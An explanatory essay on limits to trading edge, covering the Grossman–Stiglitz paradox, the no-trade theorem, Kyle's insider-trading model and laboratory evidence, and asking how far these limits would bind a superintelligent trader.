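# Limits on Any Trader's Edge: The Grossman–Stiglitz Paradox, Adaptive Markets and Superintelligence

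## What does it mean to have an edge over a market?

An edge is the ability to earn more, on average and after costs, than the market pays for the risk taken. Two ideas from economics suggest that competition limits any edge. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices cannot reflect all costly information, because if they did, nobody would earn anything by finding it. Under Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, profitable strategies appear, attract competitors and fade. Both ideas came from studying human traders. A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task, and whether the same limits would apply to it depends first on where its profits would come from.

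The definition rules out several ways of making money. People who hold a broad basket of shares for thirty years usually end up richer, but they don't have an edge, because the return they receive on average compensates them for the risk that shares fall badly. A fund that picks shares well but spends the whole gain on analysts and brokers has no edge either, and neither does a fund that is just lucky. In an interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, the Chicago economist Eugene Fama compared investors' records with 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, which will contain long runs of heads by chance. He said that when researchers track past winners, most of them look random from then on. Bad luck can also make a trader with a real edge lose money on a particular trade. The economist Fischer Black (1986) pointed out in *Noise* that good information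 gives a trader an edge but doesn't guarantee a profit.

### One share and one piece of news

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a financial world where nobody has heard of Super Mario and Nintendo shares sell for a dollar. One hedge fund learns of the game and rushes to buy shares. Its buying pushes up the price, which shrinks the profit it hoped to make.

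Suppose a share trades at $10, and a fund works out from shipping records that the company is selling far more than anyone else thinks and that the share is worth $12. Every 100,000 shares the fund buys push the price up by 10 cents, because the sellers who will accept the least sell first and the rest ask for more. Traders call this price impact. The fund pays an average of $10.50 each for its first million shares and gains $1.5 million on them once the company publishes its sales and everyone agrees on $12. It pays an average of $11.50 for the second million and gains only $0.5 million. A third million would lose money, because the price has already reached $12. The discovery is therefore worth $2 million to the fund, however much cash it has and however certain it is. A rival with the same shipping records would take part of that sum, and if there were many rivals, each would make almost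 nothing.

The example also shows why a percentage return and a sum of money can tell opposite stories. After one million shares the fund has made 14 percent on what it spent. After two million it has made 9 percent, yet it is half a million dollars richer. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, built a measure of skill on this difference. They take the fund's return before fees, R, subtract the return B of the best alternative open to a passive investor, and multiply by the money the fund manages, q:

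value added = q × (R − B)

A manager who beats the benchmark by 1 percent on $10 billion takes $100 million out of the market, while one who beats it by 10 percent on $1 million takes $100,000. "Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry" gives the example of Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, the fund beat its benchmark by 2 percent a month on average assets of about $40 million. In his last five, it did so by 0.2 percent a month on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. The gain in dollars rose from under $1 million a month to over $20 million, though someone who looked only at the percentages could conclude that Lynch's skill had faded or that his early results were luck. The average fund in the study took about $3.2 million a year. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can employ before price impact removes its profit, and a strategy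 with a high percentage return may have very little capacity.

### The efficient market hypothesis

If every trader who holds a useful fact buys or sells until the fact has lost its value, prices should end up reflecting most of what traders know. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) made this idea the standard hypothesis, under which a market is efficient when its prices at any time "fully reflect" all available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that "efficient" here refers only to information, and that efficiency follows from competition among traders, fairly free entry and cheap information. Efficiency in this sense has no bearing on whether prices are fair or whether markets spend society's money wisely.

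Fama saw that the definition was too general to test. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Franzoni, 2026) uses a more practical version from the economist Burton Malkiel, which defines efficiency relative to a specific set of information. A market is efficient with respect to that information if announcing it to everybody would not change prices, so nobody can make an economic profit by trading on it. Informational efficiency is therefore a matter of degree, and the same price can be efficient with respect to last year's prices but not to a private memo to the chief executive.

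Fama sorted the existing tests by the information they used. Weak-form tests check whether past prices help predict future returns. Semi-strong tests measure how prices adjust to public news such as earnings reports and stock splits. Strong-form tests check whether any group, such as company insiders or fund managers, has private access to information that prices don't reflect. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against the hypothesis in the first two kinds of test and only limited evidence in the third, but still called the hypothesis an extreme null that nobody should expect to be literally true. Decades later Fama told Walker that the three labels were meant to describe what researchers were testing, not the market itself.

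An efficient price can still move sharply. A drug company's shares may be equally likely to rise or fall by a third when it publishes trial results tomorrow. Today's price can be efficient as long as nobody can tell which it will be.

### Why every test needs a model of risk

Suppose a group of funds beats the market by two percentage points a year for twenty years. They may have an edge. They may also have held shares that do terribly in recessions, for which investors demand a higher return. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a figure for the normal return, the one that fairly pays for the risk, and has to get it from a model. The quantity of interest is the abnormal return, the realised return minus the normal one. In Franzoni's notation the hypothesis is that its expected value is zero, given the information I that traders have at time t:

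E(abnormal return at t + 1 | I at t) = 0

When the data contradict this equation, either the market is inefficient or the model of risk is wrong, and the test cannot show which. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. For example, a 1989 study by Richard Ippolito found that mutual funds earned 0.83 percent more than their benchmark. Franzoni recounts that this surplus vanished once researchers used a model that also accounted for company size and share price relative to book value, so what had looked like skill was a preference for certain kinds of shares.

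The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. The market's average daily return is about 0.04 percent, so no sensible model of risk will explain a 5 percent jump in a share's price on an announcement. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen lately to keep rising for a while, is also hard to explain by risk, because the set of rising shares changes so quickly. In the conversation with Walker, Fama called momentum one of the embarrassments of market efficiency, but he doubted that professional managers profit from it.

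A profitable rule found in old data is weak evidence that anyone had, or could have had, an edge, because the rule may be visible only in hindsight. Franzoni gives the example of a company whose average dividend nobody knows. By chance it pays an unusually large dividend, so investors sensibly raise their estimate of the average and the price goes up. Over later years the price drifts back as ordinary dividends arrive. A researcher with the full record sees a pattern that would have made money, but investors at the time could not have used it because the later dividends that reveal it had not yet been paid.

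### Who loses when an informed trader wins

The fund in the example bought two million shares worth $12 each at an average of $11. If the sellers had suspected that the buyer knew something, they would have had reason to keep their shares. In theory, this suspicion is enough to stop trade altogether. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) explains why. A buyer should pay a given price only if the share is worth more than that even after accounting for the owner's willingness to sell. The owner, reasoning the same way, treats the buyer's eagerness as a reason to keep the share. The two therefore don't trade, and private information earns nothing.

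People do trade, in huge volumes, so some of them must trade for reasons other than information about value, such as needing cash, hedging or error. Economists call them noise traders. Some mistake a rumour for knowledge, and others, as Black allowed, simply like to trade. Dow and Gorton add fund managers who have found nothing worth buying and trade anyway to appear active. As a group, noise traders lose money to the informed, and their losses pay for the research. Trading at a loss can still be reasonable, since someone who has lost a job and sells shares to pay the rent gets cash when it is needed, and someone who hedges buys a kind of insurance. How large each group is, and why the traders who are simply mistaken do not run out of money, remain open questions.

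William Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, reached a related conclusion without any theory of motives. Call investors passive if they hold every share in the market in proportion to its value, and active if they do anything else. Passive investors earn the market's return by definition. The market's return is the average over everybody's money, so active investors as a group must earn the same return before costs, and less after paying their analysts and brokers. Suppose a $100 billion market returns 8 percent in a year, and passive investors hold $60 billion of it. If one active fund with $1 billion earns 20 percent, it gains $120 million more than it would have at the market's return. The other $39 billion of active money must then earn $120 million less than it would have at the market's return, or about 7.7 percent. Each group still makes money, but their gains and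 losses relative to the market sum to zero.

The arithmetic assumes a fixed set of shares that passive investors never need to trade. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Lasse Heje Pedersen, 2018) examines this assumption. In reality, companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, so passive investors have to trade to keep their proportions right, and active investors can profit at their expense. The losing side can therefore include passive investors, but someone still has to be on it.

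### Efficient for whom?

Fama told Walker that a good question to ask about a market is "who is it efficient for?" Nearly everybody knows only what prices already reflect, but a company insider who has seen next week's results knows more. Fama thinks a very small fraction of professional investors show signs of knowing something that is missing from the price.

Yudkowsky and Soares generalize this idea and call it relative efficiency. A price, or any other estimate, is efficient relative to an observer who cannot predict the direction of its errors. They imagine visiting aliens, with science thousands of years ahead of ours, who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate will be off, but no human could say beforehand that it will be 10 percent too low, because the aliens would already have thought of any reason a human could give. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*,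 an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, argues that share prices can likewise be badly wrong, and correct sharply, even though no person can reliably forecast the correction.

Black proposed calling a market efficient if the price is between half of value and twice value, and guessed that almost all markets meet this definition at least 90 percent of the time. He said the factor of two was arbitrary, and nobody can check his guess because nobody observes value directly. Still, prices could be this far from value and be very hard to beat. A share priced at $10 might be worth $7 or $15. If no current trader can tell which, the price is efficient relative to all of them, but a more capable observer might still be able to tell.

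The efficient-market hypothesis is a claim about what present participants can predict, so the general failure of human fund managers to beat the market doesn't prove that prices are the best possible estimates. Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence might predict price trends that no fund manager could. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that one piece of knowledge does not yield unlimited money in the stock market, because trading on it corrects the price. The two positions are compatible, because a trader who can predict far more than everyone else can still exhaust the profit from each discovery by trading on it.

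### Three different ceilings

"Limit" can mean at least three things here. A limit per opportunity caps the gain from one mispricing. For example, the fund with the shipping records could make at most $2 million from them. A limit on the flow caps gains per year. If everyone on the losing side of a market gives up $5 billion a year relative to the market return, the winners together cannot gain more than $5 billion a year above it. A limit on the total caps the amount a participant could ever win. A trader who owned every share on an exchange would have nobody left there to win from.

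Evidence for one of these ceilings is often poor evidence for another. A fund that made a discovery like the shipping-records one at a thousand different companies each year would earn $2 billion a year, but never more than $2 million from any one discovery. Allan Timmermann and Clive Granger argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that stable patterns in prices disappear once many investors discover them. That limits how much any one pattern can pay, but a trader who finds new patterns faster than others can copy the old ones may keep earning for a long time.

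## Why can prices not reflect all costly information?

The fund had to pay analysts to go through the shipping records that earned it $2 million. If the share price had already reflected everything in those records, the fund could have learned the company's prospects from the price and saved the analysts' salaries, and so could every other fund. But once nobody reads the records, the price cannot reflect what is in them, and a fund that goes back to reading them will make money. Traders therefore have a reason to change what they do in either situation, which is the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox.

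Sanford Grossman published the first half of the argument in 1976. He showed that when many traders each know a little, the price can summarise their knowledge so well that each does better to trust the price than their own information. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he concluded that such a market survives only if prices are noisy enough for traders who collect information to "hide that information from other traders". Four years later, he and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how much of that information has to stay hidden.

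### A market where information has a price

The model that Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built has two assets. One is safe, and for simplicity it can be cash that earns no interest. The other is a share that pays u dollars at the end of the period:

u = θ + ε

The asset's payoff is the sum of θ (theta), which research can uncover, and ε (epsilon), which nobody can observe. Any trader may pay c dollars to see θ before trading. The two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve. The ratio of their variances, n = var(θ)/var(ε), measures how good the information is. At n = 1, θ explains half of the variation in the payoff, and at n = 99 it explains 99 percent.

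The traders are identical and cautious. Each of them values final wealth W at −e^(−aW), where a higher a means a stronger dislike of risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because people with such preferences take the same dollar gamble whether they are rich or poor. A trader who has paid, and who faces a price P, wants to hold

(θ − P) / (a × var(ε))

shares, which is the expected gain per share divided by risk aversion times the remaining risk. A trader who hasn't paid follows the same rule with less knowledge, and replaces θ with the best estimate of u given the price, and var(ε) with the larger uncertainty that the price leaves.

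The non-payers have watched the market long enough to know how prices relate to payoffs, so a high price makes them more optimistic about θ. If only the payers' information moved the price, the non-payers could work out θ exactly. But the number of shares on offer per trader, x, also varies at random, and nobody observes it. A high price may therefore mean that the payers have seen good news or that few shares are for sale. In the model, the random variation in x has the same effect as the noise traders.

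How much a non-payer can learn follows from the fact that all the shares must end up with someone. Anyone who sees the price can calculate what the non-payers will buy at that price. The payers must hold the rest. If a fraction λ (lambda) of traders have paid, this reasoning leads a non-payer to the quantity

w = θ − (a × var(ε) / λ) × (x − average x)

and no further. It is θ with a blur caused by supply. The blur shrinks when more traders pay, because their orders then weigh more against the random supply. It also shrinks when traders are bolder or the remaining risk is smaller, since each payer then trades harder on the same news.

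### Why the number of payers settles

Grossman and Stiglitz compare the expected utility of the two groups. Their comparison can be rearranged into the sum that a trader would be willing to pay to see θ:

value of seeing θ = (1/2a) × ln( var(u given P) / var(ε) )

The numerator is the uncertainty of a trader who knows only the price, and the denominator is the uncertainty of one who knows θ. When few traders pay to learn θ, the price reveals little about it, so the fraction is large and research is well worth its cost. As more traders pay, the price reveals more of what they know, and the value of seeing θ falls.

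In a worked example with a = 1, c = $0.05, var(u) = 2, var(x) = 0.01 and information quality n = 1, θ and ε each have a variance of 1.

| Share of traders who pay | Share of θ's variance the price hides | Value of seeing θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $0.35 |
| 10% | 50% | $0.20 |
| 29% | 10.5% | $0.05 |
| 50% | 3.8% | $0.02 |
| 100% | 1.0% | $0.005 |

If 10 percent of traders pay for the information, the other 90 percent are passing up something worth 20 cents that costs 5, so some of them will start paying. If half of all traders pay, each payer is spending 5 cents on something worth 2, so some will stop. The market settles when 29 percent pay, because a trader then does equally well whether or not they pay. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

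The share that stays hidden follows in two steps. Setting the value of θ equal to c gives

var(u given P) = e^(2ac) × var(ε)

A non-payer's uncertainty about u is var(ε), which nobody can remove, plus whatever part of θ's variance the price hides. The hidden part must therefore equal (e^(2ac) − 1) × var(ε). Dividing by var(θ) turns it into a share:

hidden share of θ's variance = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

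In the formula, the share of information that the price does not reveal depends only on the cost of research (c), the traders' caution (a) and the quality of the information (n). When a × c is small, this share is close to 2ac/n, so halving the cost of research roughly halves it.

Suppose that research improves until it explains 99 percent of the payoff's variance, while var(u) stays at 2 and the cost at 5 cents. The price then reveals all but about 0.1 percent of θ's variance, although only 4 percent of traders pay for research. Because these traders face very little risk, each one's position varies about seven times as much as at n = 1, so a few of them are enough to push the price close to θ. Total spending on research falls from about 1.5 cents per trader in the market to about 0.2 cents. A market can therefore be very close to informationally efficient with hardly anyone doing research.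 Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to redefine the idea of an efficient market, not destroy it.

### More noise, more research

More noise at first makes prices less informative, but it also leads more traders to pay for information, and their trading cancels the added noise exactly. Grossman and Stiglitz call this result remarkable. If var(x) rises from 0.01 to 0.04 in the n = 1 market while 29 percent of traders still pay, the hidden share rises from 10.5 to 32 percent. Seeing θ is now worth about 14 cents, so more traders pay, until 58 percent have done so and the hidden share is back to 10.5 percent.

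The cancelling works only while some traders have not paid for the information. In this example, everyone pays once var(x) reaches about 0.12, and any further noise makes the price less informative. The cancelling is also a property of a particular solution of the model. *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies* (Pálvölgyi and Venter, 2015) shows that the Grossman–Stiglitz solution is the only one in which the price changes smoothly with news and supply, but it also constructs others in which the price jumps and crashes.

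Noise still affects how much money researchers take in. Going from 29 to 58 percent doubles the market's total spending on research, even though the price is just as accurate as before. Noise traders therefore help set the limit on informed traders' profits, and measuring the accuracy of prices does not show how large those profits are.

### What the payers keep

Every payer in the example spends 5 cents to gain an advantage worth 5 cents. On average, payers buy when the share is cheap relative to what they know and sell when it is expensive, so their brokerage statements would show higher trading profits than those of non-payers. But the extra profit only covers the cost of the research. Payers therefore have no edge after costs, and a trader who is just deciding whether to pay gains nothing by paying.

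In the model, every trader who pays for information gains just enough to cover its cost, but only because they all pay the same amount for the same information. If one small trader could learn θ for 1 cent while everyone else paid 5, the others would still buy it until it was worth 5 cents, and the small trader would keep 4 cents every period. If θ cost everyone 1 cent, more traders would buy it, the asset's price would reveal more of it, and the surplus would disappear.

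Better information can be worth far more than cheaper information. In the model, nobody can see any of ε. Suppose one trader could see θ and a part of ε that accounts for half its variance. By the same formula, this knowledge would be worth about 40 cents, eight times what ordinary researchers gain before costs. Ordinary researchers could not compete this gain away, however many there were, because their trading adds only information about θ to the price. The knowledge would also be worth about 40 cents in the n = 99 market, where the price looks nearly perfect to everyone else.

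That last result depends on treating the trader as a price taker. So little is left to know in the n = 99 market that the trader has to buy or sell about seven times as many shares to gain the same 40 cents, and the model assumes those orders don't move the price. A large trader's orders would move it, which would reduce the gain. So the paradox requires mistakes in prices to be big enough to pay for the research people actually do, but it doesn't limit what someone with better research could earn from them.

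### Markets that cannot settle

The formula for the hidden share has no term for noise, so the share stays at 10.5 percent however small var(x) becomes. With a hundredth of the original noise, about 3 percent of traders pay for the information, and the hidden share is still 10.5 percent. Grossman and Stiglitz's fifth theorem covers the case with no noise at all, where the result is different.

If x never varies, w equals θ, and the price reveals θ even if only a tiny fraction of traders pay for research. Each payer then realizes that the price would be just as informative if he or she didn't pay the 5 cents, and stops paying. But if they all stop, the price contains no information about θ, and seeing θ is worth 35 cents. So at any value of λ, including zero, some traders would want to change their choice. The exception is when research costs at least as much as the first buyer would gain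 from it (e^(ac) ≥ √(1 + n)). Then nobody pays, and the market settles at a price that reflects no research.

Perfect information causes the same breakdown even when there is noise. If var(ε) is zero, a trader who pays to learn θ faces no risk and will buy or sell without limit at any price other than θ. The price therefore has to equal θ, and traders can read θ from it without paying. This time the breakdown occurs however expensive the research is, because the model puts no upper limit on what the first trader to pay would gain.

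Opening new markets can also eliminate the equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz imagine adding a security that pays $1 if the share does better than average. Traders who had not paid for information would then see two prices that depend on two unknowns, θ and x, and under weak assumptions they could solve for both. Noise would no longer hide the information, and the market would have no equilibrium. On this argument, competitive markets work only because the cost of running them limits their number.

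In their sixth theorem, Grossman and Stiglitz show that trade shrinks towards zero as noise disappears, because almost everyone comes to agree with the price. A market with running costs would therefore close for lack of trade before it reached the point where no equilibrium exists. They state the same result for information that becomes perfect while the noise stays the same, but here the theorem needs a correction. Trade prompted by news about θ does shrink. In the worked example, solving the model's condition that all shares find a holder shows its typical size (its standard deviation) falling from 0.021 shares per trader at n = 1 to 0.003 at n = 99. But the random supply from people selling for cash still needs buyers. Non-payers can't detect it, so the few payers absorb nearly all of it, and the typical size of total trade rises from about 0.07 to 0.10 shares.

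### Why information alone does not produce trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, begin with a grain trader who receives a private crop report midway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the trader can't profit from the report. Nobody pays for information in their model, and the result holds however the market is organised, so it is more general than Dow and Gorton's account of suspicion between buyer and seller, though it rests on the same idea.

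The theorem has four conditions. No trader seeks risk. Before the news arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit some of them without hurting others. They may disagree about how likely a good harvest is, but they agree on how to read the evidence, so they all assign the same probability to a given report if the harvest is going to be good. Finally, when a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts it, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, private news cannot lead to a trade that makes anyone better off, and if everyone dislikes risk rather than being indifferent to it, the news leads to no trade at all.

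The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that, after the news arrives, everyone accepts some trade and at least one person strictly gains by it. Because all this is common knowledge, everyone can recognise the circumstances in which they would all accept. Before the news came, they could have signed a contract to make the trade whenever those circumstances arose, which would have helped someone without hurting anyone. But they had already made every trade of that kind, so the supposed trade cannot exist.

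Milgrom and Stokey also use a small betting game to show how this reasoning rules out a bet that looks attractive. In a version adapted to the harvest, trader 1 wins a dollar from trader 2 if the crop is good and loses a dollar if it is bad. The clue to the harvest is a randomly drawn number from 1 to 5, and each trader learns only roughly what it is.

| Clue | Chance of this clue | Chance of a good crop | What trader 1 learns | What trader 2 learns |
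|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. Trader 1 knows that it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of a good crop at two in three. Trader 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance of a bad crop at two in three. Each expects to win, so they agree to bet.

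If they think harder, they will refuse the bet. Trader 2 would never bet after clue 1, because a good crop is then very likely. So if trader 1 learns "1 or 2" and trader 2 is willing to bet, the clue must be 2. That is bad for trader 1, who should refuse. By the same logic, trader 1 would never bet after clue 5, so trader 2 should refuse after learning "4 or 5". Both would accept only after clue 3, when the bet has even odds, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly would turn that down. A footnote in the paper credits the economist Milton Harris with calling this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's remark about not wanting to join any club that would have him as a member.

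Prices can still move when nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey show that if the market reopens after the news, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in prices reveals everything that the traders collectively know. In any equilibrium, a trader who sees the price change learns nothing more from his or her own private information. Milgrom and Stokey argue that even a small trader cannot speculate on private news at nearly unchanged prices, because other people draw conclusions from any attempt to use it. Earlier economists had argued that a small trader could.

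Real traders speculate a great deal, so at least one of the conditions must fail. The random supply in Grossman and Stiglitz's model violates the second condition, because people keep arriving with shares they would rather not hold, and trading with them can benefit both sides. Both theories therefore require some people to trade for reasons other than information. Otherwise, research earns nothing, and informed traders have nobody to profit from.

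### Ways out of the paradox

Several economists have looked for a market in which prices reveal all or nearly all information and research still pays. Each changes a different assumption.

In the 1980 model, traders who don't buy information can learn from a price before anyone has traded at it. Martin Hellwig's *Zur Informationseffizienz des Kapitalmarktes* ("On the informational efficiency of the capital market", 1982) assumes that they learn only from the prices of completed trades, so they are always one period behind. When periods are very short, little happens in each one, so these traders know almost everything the informed traders know, and the price is close to what it would be if everyone were informed. Yet an informed trader's average gain per period does not fall to zero as periods get shorter. The informed traders' advantage shrinks, but so does the risk of holding the share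 for one period, so they take bigger positions. Only a few traders receive news in any one period, so their gains barely reduce anyone else's return.

This is a good answer to the claim that prices can't come close to efficiency as noise disappears. But the informed traders' positions grow without limit as the period shrinks. They can take such large positions only because the model treats each trader as too small to move the price.

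Others dropped the assumption that traders take prices as given. The unravelling in the fifth theorem depends on each payer believing that the price will stay just as informative if he or she stops paying. That belief is reasonable in a market with millions of traders, but wrong in one with five. Jackson (1991), in *Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information*, models how orders turn into a price and shows that traders who know they influence the price can find research worth paying for even when the price fully reveals what they learn. Milgrom (1981), in *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding*, had already described an auction in which bidders buy information before they bid and the final price reveals all of it. Jackson's result relies on particular assumptions about the market, so it shows that such a market is possible but not that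 it is common.

A third approach lets the same asset be worth different amounts to different people. *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Vives, 2014) uses the example of banks bidding for cash at a central bank's auction. A bank's valuation depends partly on conditions that affect every bank and partly on its own need for cash, and it learns about both at once from its research. The auction price can reveal all there is to know about the common part but not a bank's own need, so the bank still has a reason to do research. This works only while the banks' valuations are not too closely correlated. The paradox returns as they approach a single common value, unless the first bit of research costs almost nothing. This solution seems hard to apply to shares, since a share pays every owner the same dividend.

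The most recent attempt to resolve the paradox keeps a common value, gives nobody market power and has no noise. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (Breugem, 2026) attributes the paradox to constant absolute risk aversion, under which wealth does not affect the size of the gambles people take. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose that three groups of traders hold private evidence worth +2, −2 and +2 on this scale that an asset will pay $1 rather than nothing. Separately, they would put the chance of payment at 88, 12 and 88 percent. Their combined evidence is +2, or 88 percent. Under constant absolute risk aversion, a market whose traders use only their own evidence averages log-odds, so anybody can recover the total from the price. If richer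 people take larger gambles, as most macroeconomic models assume, the market averages something closer to the probabilities themselves. Different sets of evidence with the same total then lead to different prices, and nobody can infer the total from the price.

The argument so far is sound, but it describes traders who ignore what they could learn from the price. Breugem computes an equilibrium in which they do learn from it. With the evidence above, the price is 79 cents, and the pessimists raise their estimate from 12 to 67 percent, but not all the way to 88. Traders still disagree, so they trade and would pay for information.

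This second step conflicts with the no-trade theorem. Milgrom and Stokey's proof covers anyone who dislikes risk, although Breugem writes that the theorem describes only the case of constant absolute risk aversion. In this market, one trader's gain is always another's loss, so the traders' expected gains must add up to zero. But a risk-averse trader who makes proper use of the price and private evidence takes a position only if its expected gain is positive, and the gains can't all be positive if they add up to zero. The computed prices therefore can't be an exact equilibrium among fully rational traders. The same model also has an equilibrium that is consistent with the theorem, in which the price reveals everything and nobody trades. Unless this argument has a flaw, noise or some other reason to trade is still necessary.

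### Paying for information in the laboratory

In a laboratory market, experimenters can know exactly what each trader knows and what that information cost. Sunder (1992), in *Market for Information*, had participants trade an asset with an uncertain dividend and auctioned advance information about it to a fixed number of the highest bidders. The asset's price behaved much as it would if it revealed the information to everyone. Bids for the information then fell until it sold for close to nothing. This fits the first half of the paradox, that people won't pay for information they can soon infer from the price. The second half, in which traders stop buying information and the price stops reflecting it, couldn't occur because Sunder sold the information to the same number of people however little they offered.

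In other sessions, Sunder fixed the price of information and let participants decide whether to buy it. As the 1980 model predicts, the number of buyers changed, and with it how much the asset's price revealed, until buyers earned back what they had spent on the information.

In later experiments, Page and Siemroth (2017), in *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, found that traders bought so much information that the informed ones lost money on average after paying for it. The losses did not shrink as participants gained practice. People bought more if they had more to trade with, already held some inconclusive information, were less averse to risk or had less experience of financial markets.

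*Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2018) tested six versions of a market that differed in what traders had to pay for signals of the asset's value. Informed traders did better than uninformed ones, but not by enough to cover the cost of the signals, and prices did not combine the signals that traders had bought. Cost may not be the only reason. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, also by Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, could not reproduce the result of a well-known 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Sunder, in which prices had combined traders' scattered information. The researchers found that prices did combine it after they changed some features of the market, and concluded that this should be expected only in limited circumstances.

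These results count against the model's exact balance between the cost of research and its reward. Human traders can keep buying information at a loss, at least in a laboratory, where no investors withdraw their money from someone who does badly. The results also cast doubt on the assumption that everyone reads prices correctly. In the 1980 model, traders who don't buy information still extract all the information in the price. If real traders extract less, someone who buys no information but draws better conclusions from public prices might earn a profit that the model leaves out.

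## How much can one better-informed trader take?

Grossman and Stiglitz's model leaves out price impact, which matters a great deal to a trader who knows far more than everyone else. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out what such a trader can earn when large orders move the price. Kyle calls this trader the insider, but the model applies equally to someone who learned what a share is worth through better analysis.

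### Kyle's model

The simplest version has one round of trading and three kinds of participants. The insider knows the value of the share, v, and orders x shares. Noise traders together order a random number of shares, u, which is negative when they sell more than they buy. Market makers, the dealers who fill these orders, see only the total, x + u. They compete, so they set the price at their best estimate of v given that total, and they break even on average. The insider and the market makers are indifferent to risk.

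Before trading, the market makers expect the share to be worth p0, with a standard deviation of σv. The noise traders' total averages zero, with a standard deviation of σu. Both v and u follow bell curves. When the market makers see net buying, they raise the price:

price = p0 + λ × (x + u)

Here λ is the amount by which one share moves the price. (It has nothing to do with the λ of the Grossman–Stiglitz model, which was the fraction of traders who pay for research.) The insider can't see the noise traders' orders but knows that they average zero, so the expected profit is

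x × (v − p0 − λx)

A larger order covers more shares but earns less profit on each. The best order is x = (v − p0)/2λ, which on average moves the price halfway to the share's value and earns (v − p0)²/4λ.

The market makers know that the insider reasons this way, and they choose λ accordingly. With bell curves, their best estimate of v rises by the covariance of v and the total order, divided by the variance of the total order, for each share of net buying. Under the insider's rule the covariance is σv²/2λ and the variance is σv²/4λ² + σu². Setting their ratio equal to λ and solving gives

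λ = σv / (2σu)

So market makers move the price further when the insider is likely to know a lot, and less when heavy noise trading could easily account for the orders. Because (v − p0)² averages σv², the insider's average profit is σv²/4λ, which becomes

average profit = ½ × σu × σv

Suppose a share is priced at $10, its value has a standard deviation of $2, and noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. Net buying of 100,000 shares then raises the price by $1. If the share is worth $12, the insider buys 100,000 shares at an expected price of $11 and expects to make $100,000. If it is worth $14, the insider buys 200,000 shares and expects to make $400,000. If it is worth $10, the insider doesn't trade. Averaged over all possible values, the insider's expected profit is $100,000. Noise traders lose the same amount on average, because the market makers break even.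 Having more cash would not increase the insider's expected profit.

A trader with an imperfect signal earns less. If the signal explains 4 percent of the variance in the share's value, the trader's estimate has a standard deviation of 40 cents, a fifth of the value's own $2, and the average profit is $20,000. A perfect signal explains 25 times as much of the variance, but the trader earns only five times as much because market makers who know the trader is perfectly informed move the price five times as far for each share traded.

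The insider couldn't take more by placing orders in a cleverer way. Kyle showed that his solution was the only one in which orders and prices follow straight-line rules, and *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (Monteiro and Tourky, 2026) proved that there are no other solutions of any kind. The paper also proved that noise traders lose at most ½ × σu × σv on average, however complicated the insider's rule for turning information into orders, as long as market makers price correctly for that rule. The proof depends on the bell curves.

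### Trading all day

With many rounds of trading, the insider can buy a little at a time. Kyle showed that as the rounds become continuous, the average profit rises to σu × σv, double the one-round figure, or $200,000 in the example. By the end of the day, the price reaches the share's true value.

Kyle's equations also show that the extra money comes from pricing errors that noise traders introduce during the day. If the share is worth exactly its opening price of $10, an insider who can trade only once can't profit from knowing this. An insider who can trade all day still expects to make $100,000, because noise traders keep pushing the price away from $10 and the insider knows the share's true value. On average, half of this second insider's profit comes from the error in the opening price and half from the later errors.

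Market makers can't detect the insider from the pattern of total orders. *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (2023) explains that in Kyle's equilibrium, total orders over the day follow the same probability distribution as the noise traders' orders alone. It calls an insider strategy with this property "inconspicuous". Back (1992), in *Insider Trading in Continuous Time*, solved the continuous-time version of Kyle's model for general distributions of the share's value, not just bell curves.

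### Rivals with the same information

A single insider holds back because each extra share raises the price of all the others. Two insiders who both know v hold back less, since part of the cost of each one's buying falls on the other. Solving the one-round model for N equally informed insiders shows that their total profit is 2√N/(N + 1) times what one would earn alone. In the example:

| Insiders | Total profit | Profit for each | Share of the variance in value that the price still hides |
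|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 2 | $94,300 | $47,100 | 33% |
| 10 | $57,500 | $5,750 | 9% |
| 100 | $19,800 | $198 | 1% |

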